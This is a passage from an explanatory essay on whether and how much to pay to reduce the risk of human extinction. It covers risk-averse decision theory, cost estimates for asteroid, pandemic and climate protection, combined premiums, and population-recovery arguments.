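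The answer changes again if the technology also saves lives. Even with an η of 3, Jones finds that people should accept a 25% risk of extinction if the technology would halve death rates, because to each person, dying from artificial intelligence is no worse than dying from cancer. That is reasonable for someone who counts only people now alive, but not for someone who also counts later generations, because people who die of cancer may leave descendants, while extinction leaves none.

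### When extinction is not the worst outcome

A fire is the worst thing that can happen to the family in the example. The comparison with insurance assumes that extinction is likewise the worst thing that can happen to humanity, but some futures might be worse. If so, survival is itself a gamble, and risk-averse people may have a reason not to prolong it.

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) develops this argument using the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of choice. Under her theory, people can reasonably avoid risk even when each extra unit of what they might gain is worth the same to them. Pettigrew gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but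 it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

Buchak's rule starts with the value of the worst outcome. It then adds each improvement on that outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. In ordinary expected value, the weight is the probability itself. In Pettigrew's version, it is the probability raised to a power k, and people are risk-averse if k is above 1. If k is 2, an even chance of 100 species is worth

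100 × 0.5² = 25

species for certain. Any k above about 1.03 is enough for Sheila to choose the safe reserve.

Pettigrew applies the rule to four possible futures, measuring value in years of extremely happy human life. In the worst, 10 billion people at a time live in misery for a billion years, perhaps as slaves of a small ruling group. The last column gives the weight of each future if k is 2.

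| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | almost 99% | 98% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 2% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million |

In expectation, these prospects are worth about 10¹⁴ happy years, nearly all from the long and happy future. If k is 2, that future's weight falls by a factor of 100,000 and the miserable future's weight doubles. The total is then about −1.9 × 10¹², which is worse than certain extinction. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, calculates that extinction ranks higher whenever k is above about 1.38.

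Pettigrew therefore imagines a donor choosing between a charity that works for a long and happy future and one that works for a painless end to humanity. If k is at least 1.5, a moderate level of caution, the second charity is the better choice. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the theory of value behind this result rather than accept it, and he leaves open whether they are right.

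The result depends heavily on the middling future, which is by far the most likely. Even if that future lasts a billion years, it is worth only 10¹¹ happy years, equivalent to ten excellent years for 10 billion people. If it were worth 300 excellent years for that many people, survival would be better than extinction at a k of 2. Anyone who expects an ordinary long future to be moderately good can therefore be quite risk-averse and still want humanity to survive.

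### Whose attitude to risk should count

Pettigrew also argues that people should sometimes be cautious on behalf of others. In his example, the leader of eight climbers roped together must decide alone whether to try a dangerous stretch. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because someone making a decision that might seriously harm others should give extra weight to the most cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who likes taking risks should be cautious when deciding for them.

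*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) offers a simpler explanation of the climbing case. The leader should turn back because people shouldn't expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient generally is.

They add that future people's attitudes to risk may depend on the choice itself. Suppose someone can have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or a different child later, whose life will certainly be satisfactory. The first child would grow up cautious, which favours waiting, while the second would grow up to love risk, which favours having a child now. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude will favour the other option.

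Mogensen raises a related problem. To respect each person's attitude to risk, one has to work out how good a gamble is for that person. But someone who exists only if the gamble turns out a certain way has no level of well-being in the other cases, so this can't be worked out for them. These replies weaken the claim that everyone has to be cautious about the future, but they don't show that a donor who is already cautious should be less so.

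### Whether extinction is the safe option

Pettigrew's model also assumes there is little uncertainty about how good or bad extinction would be. Mogensen objects that animals would remain, and their lives might go well or badly. If artificial intelligence caused the extinction, it might shape a large part of the universe according to values that nobody can predict. Survival might then be the safer choice.

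His other reply is that uncertainty about well-being elsewhere can make a gamble worth taking. Suppose someone with a k of 2 can have two units of well-being for certain or an even chance of one or four. The gamble is worth 1.75 to them, so they take the certain two. Now suppose the world already contains an unknown amount of well-being, with a 20% chance of 0, a 60% chance of 5 and a 20% chance of 10. Buchak's rule, applied to the total, gives 5.4 for the safe option and 5.57 for the gamble. The gamble is now better because the person already faces a lot of risk and the gamble adds little to it.

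Mogensen applies this to Pettigrew's four futures. He assumes a 60% chance that there is no life beyond Earth, a 20% chance that the universe contains 10²⁵ units of happiness and a 20% chance that it contains an equal amount of suffering. Survival is then better than extinction even for someone with a k of 21. He calls these assumptions very crude. They also make the choice depend on distant planets that nobody on Earth can affect, which was one of the objections to putting an upper limit on value.

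Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that someone who wants to avoid a long and miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarian rule. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given fall in the probability of misery is better if it makes a good or middling future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. They also doubt that anyone could bring about a painless extinction, since everyone on Earth would have to agree to it. Attempts to hasten extinction would probably involve violence, and could make a miserable future more likely if they failed.

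They also find an odd result in Buchak's theory. Suppose there is a 30% chance that every civilisation will become a dystopia and a 70% chance that every one will become a utopia, and that someone with a k of 2 thinks this gamble too risky for any planet. Humanity can end now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of also preventing a civilisation from arising on a neighbouring planet. Waiting might therefore remove a second gamble that this person finds unacceptable. Yet if a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100, the theory gives ending now a value of −2 and waiting a lower value of −15.5. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't decide whether this is enough reason to abandon the theory.

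The dispute matters most to people who care about the whole future. If only people alive today count, a billion years of misery matters little, because nearly all of it would come after their deaths, and extinction remains close to the worst outcome.

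## What a payment buys, and what several risks cost together

The test requires the risk reduction, Δp, as well as the cost of extinction. Nobody can observe Δp, so researchers estimate it from the size of a danger, the share of it that a programme would remove and the programme's cost, any of which may be a guess.

### Asteroids

In *asteroid detection* (2013), the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy noted that asteroids are easier to study than most global risks, because astronomers can estimate how many there are and count those they have found. An asteroid big enough to cause extinction hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so the risk is about one in a million per century.

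Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated what it would cost to save lives by finding and deflecting such asteroids. He assumed that a defence system would halve the risk, and that 10 billion people would otherwise be alive at any time for 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. The expected benefit is then

½ × 10⁻⁶ × 1.6 × 10¹⁶ = 8 × 10⁹ years of life

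*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports his result as about $2.50 per year of life. It puts the system's cost at $1 billion, but $2.50 fits the other inputs only if the system costs about $20 billion over the century.

At $20 billion, the asteroid deflection system is worth buying even if we count only people now alive. Using the earlier loss of $8 × 10¹⁶, it breaks even if it reduces the risk of extinction by 2.5 in 10 million, and it would reduce the risk by 5 in 10 million if it worked half the time. AI Impacts also assumes that success rate, but warns that people may not yet be able to deflect asteroids that large.

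The next dollar spent on detecting asteroids may buy much less than the average one. *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* (Newberry) updates Matheny's estimate with newer data and examines what astronomers have spent on detection. They have already found nearly all the largest asteroids, so further searching removes little of the extinction risk. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on detection saves 300,000 future lives. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) quotes this figure alongside an expected future of 10²⁴ lives. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that $1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by about 3 in a trillion.

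If only people now alive count, that reduction is worth $240,000, and the search costs about 4,000 times as much. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, the reduction is worth $300 billion, far more than the search costs. Matheny's system is worth buying in either case, but the search for the last few giants is worth its cost only if future people count.

New telescopes may still be worth their cost, since they also find smaller asteroids, which strike far more often. *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, describes a model in which the Vera Rubin telescope, which opened in 2025, is worth using to find asteroids if a life is worth more than $1.18 million. Adding NEO Surveyor, a space telescope planned for 2027, makes sense if a life is worth more than $3 million, and American agencies use much higher values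 than that.

### Pandemics

Thorstad questioned the length of the future assumed in the cost estimates for pandemic defence. The risk reduction assumed in those estimates is at least as doubtful.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie start from a World Bank estimate that spending $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to a minimum standard and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Keeping this up for a century would cost $250 billion, the figure Thorstad used. They assume this would reduce existential risk by only 1%, because anyone who designed a disease to kill everyone would also design it to defeat medicine. No data support the 1%, which they offer as a cautious guess.

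They estimate the existential risk in three ways. One uses a survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median answer was a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 and 0.05% from a natural one. Another starts with the chance that research on dangerous viruses causes a pandemic, and assumes that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary".

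The third way extends a pattern in past attacks and wars. For biological and chemical terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If the pattern continues, the chance that a given attack kills more than 5 billion people is

(5 × 10⁹)^(−0.5) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

They assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that such a disaster ends in extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million a year. But they extrapolate from attacks that mostly killed a handful of people to one that kills most of humanity, and nothing in the record shows that the pattern holds that far.

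The table gives the reduction that $250 billion buys under each estimate, and its value at the loss of $8 × 10¹⁶.

| Source of the risk estimate | Risk per century | Reduction, at 1% of the risk | Value to people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.05% to 2% | 5 to 200 in a million | $400 billion to $16 trillion |
| Virus research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 0.016 to 0.8 in a million | $1.3 billion to $64 billion |
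| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | 0.5 to 1.4 in a million | $40 billion to $112 billion |

The programme passes the test using the survey's figures but fails it using the other two sets. Millett and Snyder-Beattie get a similar result when they discount future benefits at 5% a year. Saving a year of life then costs $1,300 to $52,000 using the survey's figures, which compares well with ordinary medicine, but at least $190,000 using the other two sets.

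This leaves out the pandemics that humanity would survive. Shulman and Thornley's calculation for Covid-19 applies here too. If the programme prevents one such pandemic in five, as the World Bank's estimate suggests, it saves the United States alone about 13 times what it costs, regardless of its effect on the risk of extinction.

Some protection costs very little. In 2017, the office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. The equivalent body for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Counting only the benefit to people now alive, spending $1 million breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 80 billion. It is hard to know whether a few more officials would achieve that, but $1 million a year seems unlikely to be the right amount.

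### A price for one chance in ten thousand

In a general estimate written in 2016 and updated in 2018, AI Impacts put the cost of lowering the probability of extinction by 0.01% at $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion a year, every year from 2015 to 2100. The top of the range is over 3,000 times the bottom.

Both ends of the range come from climate change. By one estimate, the chance of an "infinite impact" from climate change, a category close to extinction, is 0.01% over 200 years. By another, holding greenhouse gases to the equivalent of 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide, instead of 700, would cut the chance of 6 °C of warming from 11% to 1.2%. AI Impacts assumed that the extinction risk would shrink in the same proportion, by 0.0088 percentage points. For the high end, it divided the cost of cutting emissions, about 1 to 2% of world output, by that reduction. For the low end, it assumed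 that geoengineering, which cools the planet artificially, would remove the same risk for $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

The next table adds up 86 years of payments without discounting. Each measure reduces the risk by 100 in a million, so it passes if its break-even reduction is smaller than that.

| Measure | Total cost | Break-even, people now alive | Break-even, 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
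| Geoengineering | $95 billion to $980 billion | 1.2 to 12 in a million | 1 to 10 in a trillion |
| Asteroid defence, scaled up | $5 trillion | 62 in a million | 50 in a trillion |
| Cutting emissions | $112 trillion to $301 trillion | 1,400 to 3,800 in a million | 1,100 to 3,000 in a trillion |

With the larger loss, every measure is worth at least 30,000 times its cost, so the width of the range hardly matters. With the smaller loss, geoengineering is still easily worth its cost, but emission cuts cost 14 to 38 times what the fall in extinction risk is worth, so people who count only present lives can't justify the cuts by extinction risk alone. This isn't an argument against cutting emissions, because most of the benefit comes from preventing floods, droughts and other harm short of extinction.

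The asteroid row is hypothetical. The total risk from asteroids up to 2100 is less than one in a million, so no amount of spending on asteroid defence could reduce it by 100 in a million.

AI Impacts wanted the estimate mainly as a guide to the cost of reducing the risk from artificial superintelligence, though it admits that costs in one field may be a poor guide to costs in another. It chose climate change and asteroids because data existed on measures against them, but people may have gathered that data because the measures were good value, which would make safety look too cheap. The estimates could also be too high, because they are for complete solutions, and the first dollars spent on a neglected danger usually achieve more than the last. Some measures even save money, as nuclear disarmament does when it removes the cost of maintaining weapons.

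### Whether prevention saves the whole future

All these comparisons multiply the risk reduction by the whole of L. Some critics of the largest estimates think this is a mistake, because preventing extinction this year may not make a very long future any more likely.

Suppose the possible futures are worth 0, 9, 99, 999 and so on, up to almost 10¹⁰⁰, and extinction this year is the one worth 0. A measure removes a 1% chance of it. If humanity instead dies out slightly later, in the future worth 9, the gain is

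0.01 × 9 = 0.09

This result would hold even if the best futures were a billion times better, because the measure has not made them more likely. The critics think it is much easier to turn a terrible future into a slightly better one than into a magnificent one. They add that when researchers can measure a policy's effects, as in public health, those effects seem to fade within a few centuries at most.

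The usual reply is that humanity's chance of reaching a distant year is its chance of surviving this year, multiplied by its chance of surviving next year if it gets that far, and so on. Raising the first number from 99% to 100% raises the product by about 1%, unless later years become more dangerous by just enough to cancel the gain. There is no general reason to expect that.

A man with 48 years left to live is about to play one round of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers. The round lasts a second, but it lowers his life expectancy by 8 years. Someone who takes the gun away gives him back all 8 years.

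The reply succeeds unless the measure only postpones the danger. If the man will play tomorrow instead, taking the gun away today gains him less than a day. Delaying the building of a dangerous weapon by a year may be similar if nobody uses the year to make it safer. People who multiply by the whole of L therefore have to show that the danger will pass.

Those who give this reply also accept Thorstad's point about a time of perils. The example supports the largest estimates only if humanity's risk of extinction is high now and will soon be low.

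### Paying for several protections at once

The analysis so far covers one premium at a time, but people face several dangers and may want protection from all of them. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that a set of payments can be a bad bargain even if each would be worth making on its own.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen later unless people prevent them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. With an η of 2 and no discounting, people would give up as much as 40% to prevent one of them, so preventing either one is worthwhile when considered alone. The table sets present consumption at 100 and uses their measure of welfare, in which numbers closer to zero are better.

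| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 25 | −5.00 |
| One | 65 | 32.5 | −4.62 |
| Both | 42.25 | 42.25 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent one catastrophe and suffer the other. Once people have paid for the first project, they are poorer, and a further sacrifice hurts more. They would give up 60% of consumption to prevent both, not 80%. If w₁ is the most they would pay to prevent the first, and w₁₂ the most they would pay to prevent both, the second project is worth adding only if its cost is less than

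(w₁₂ − w₁) / (1 − w₁) = (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 33%

Since it costs 35%, it fails.

With more than two projects, people have to compare whole combinations. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes, where the project to prevent the first has by far the largest margin of benefit over cost. That project is the best choice if people can do only one, and doing all three is better still. But the best plan is to prevent the second and third catastrophes and not the first, so people who started with the most attractive project and worked down the list would miss it.

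The catastrophes in these examples make people poorer but don't kill them. The same conflict can arise with extinction. Suppose survival is worth 200 years of consumption, η is 2, and two programmes each lower the risk by 0.4 percentage points. By Weitzman's formula, either programme is worth up to 44% of a year's consumption, and the two together are worth up to 62%. If each costs 40% of what people have when they pay for it, either is worth buying on its own, but buying both takes 64%, which is worse than buying neither. With an η of 1 the conflict disappears, because giving up 40% then hurts people equally however little they have left.

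A project's value also depends on what other dangers people face. People would give up 40% to prevent one of Martin and Pindyck's catastrophes when the other also exists, but only 33% if it were the sole threat. The second catastrophe makes the future poorer, so whatever people can save for that future matters more. A second extinction risk instead lowers the value of preventing the first, because the people saved may die in the second.

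*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2021) later extended the model to catastrophes that kill people. The 1918 flu killed around 4 to 5% of people in Europe and the United States but barely reduced what the survivors consumed. In the working paper, Martin and Pindyck (2020) use the value of a statistical life to convert such deaths into an equally bad fall in consumption. That value is meant for small risks, and even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. They find that people should give up 10% or more of consumption every year to eliminate major pandemics, partly because people also face the threat of economic collapses.

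The conflict is slight for the sums that governments usually discuss. If people have already paid five premiums of 0.1% of their income, the sixth hurts only about 1% more than the first did. But a thousand premiums, each taking 0.1% of what is left, would take 63% of income in total. Someone who approves every premium because it is negligible beside the loss may therefore end up poor through small premiums alone.

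### What else the money could do

A premium that passes the test may still be a poor use of money, because the best alternative use might do more good.

Alexandrie and Eden quote an estimate that bed nets save a life from malaria for about $5,000. At that price, $100 billion would save 20 million lives. A premium of the same size would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.25 percentage points to save as many people now alive in expectation, which is 2,000 times the break-even reduction. No one could spend $100 billion on bed nets and keep saving lives at $5,000 each, and a government that values its own citizens' lives at $10 million is not choosing between these two projects. But for a donor who can choose between them, the higher threshold is the relevant one.

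If 10¹⁶ future lives count, the comparison again seems to favour preventing extinction. The premium then needs to lower the risk by only 2 in a billion to do as much good as saving 20 million lives with bed nets. But this assumes that saving someone from malaria doesn't affect how many people live in later centuries, and Alexandrie and Eden argue that it may.

Their target is an assumption in Parfit's comparison, that the survivors of a catastrophe would eventually restore the population to what it would have been. They examine three explanations of how many children people have:

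- **Social norms.** If people have as many children as their culture expects, a disaster that kills half the population leaves it half as large as it would have been for as long as the norms last.
- **Natural resources.** If land and other resources limit the population, survivors have more for each person, raise larger families and fill the gap. This is the theory of Thomas Malthus.
- **Wages and wealth.** In a model by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, survivors are richer and can afford more children, but higher wages also make time away from work more costly. With standard inputs, losses above about 13% of the population grow larger in the long run.

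Only the second explanation guarantees recovery, and economists generally think it describes modern families poorly, since birth rates have fallen as people have become richer. It could apply again if the population one day grew until energy or land limited it.

A disaster can destroy farms and factories as well as people. If a war killed half the population and destroyed half its capital, the survivors would have the same wages and wealth per head as before. In standard economic models, they would have as many children each as before, and the population would stay at half its former size indefinitely.

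Alexandrie and Eden turn this around to find spending with permanent benefits. Saving a life with bed nets costs $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. Together these payments enlarge the population and its capital in the same proportion, so the increase should last. At $45,000 for each extra person, $100 adds about 0.0022 of a person to a population of 8 billion. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, the gain is

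(0.0022 / 8 × 10⁹) × 10²⁴ ≈ 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives

That is over 1,000 times what Greaves and MacAskill estimate for $100 spent on pandemic defence.

If $100 billion could enlarge the whole future population by about 2.8 in 10,000, then spending it on prevention instead is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least that much. A larger future doesn't change this break-even reduction, because it makes preventing extinction and enlarging the population more valuable in the same proportion. The argument that C/L is close to zero when L is enormous therefore works only if the cost is temporary.

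Alexandrie and Eden caution against taking their figure literally. It assumes that one model of family size will hold for as long as humanity lasts, however technology changes birth and death. Any eventual limit on resources would eliminate the gain. Their more general argument also assumes that governments already divide their money so that the last dollar spent on each danger does equal good for people now alive. Shulman and Thornley's figures suggest that governments neglect the largest dangers even by that standard, in which case extra money would do more good there.

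Still, defenders of prevention need to justify the assumption that its costs fade while its benefits last for ever. If they think the population always recovers, they have to say what limits it, and permanently raising that limit would also have a permanent benefit. One proposed limit is the number of galaxies people can reach, which falls by about 2 in 10 billion every year as the universe expands. If that is the limit, a precaution that delays the settlement of space by a year permanently loses about 2 ten-billionths of the future, and it is worth the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than that.

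### When prevention adds a danger

Elster's climate example had some risk of extinction on both sides of the choice. With a finite loss, people can subtract one risk from the other. If a measure removes a risk of Δp but creates a new risk of q, it is worth paying for when

C < (Δp − q) × L

If q is larger than Δp, the measure is harmful even when it costs nothing, and a larger L makes it worse.

The low end of AI Impacts' range is open to this objection. Geoengineering is cheap, but AI Impacts notes that it carries dangers, especially if people govern it badly or use it before they understand it. Suppose it removes a risk of 8.8 in 100,000 but has a 5 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction in some other way. The net reduction is 3.8 in 100,000, so each unit of safety costs more than twice as much. If the new risk is 10 in 100,000, geoengineering increases the total risk and isn't worth buying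 as protection against extinction at any price.

Asteroid defence has a similar problem if it relies on nuclear explosives, because a country that keeps them ready for asteroids could also use them in a war. An extinction-level impact is so unlikely that even a very small increase in the chance of an extinction-level war would cancel the benefit.

Research on viruses may be the most pressing case. Scientists have made flu viruses spread more easily, partly to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite an estimate that accidents in American research of this kind have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of starting a global pandemic each year. They multiply this by eight to include deliberate misuse and laboratories elsewhere. They also assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, which puts the risk from this research at up to 8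 in 10 million a year. If all those catastrophes were extinctions, the expected loss to people now alive would be up to $64 billion a year. The research would reduce the overall risk only if it lowered the risk from other pandemics by more than it added.
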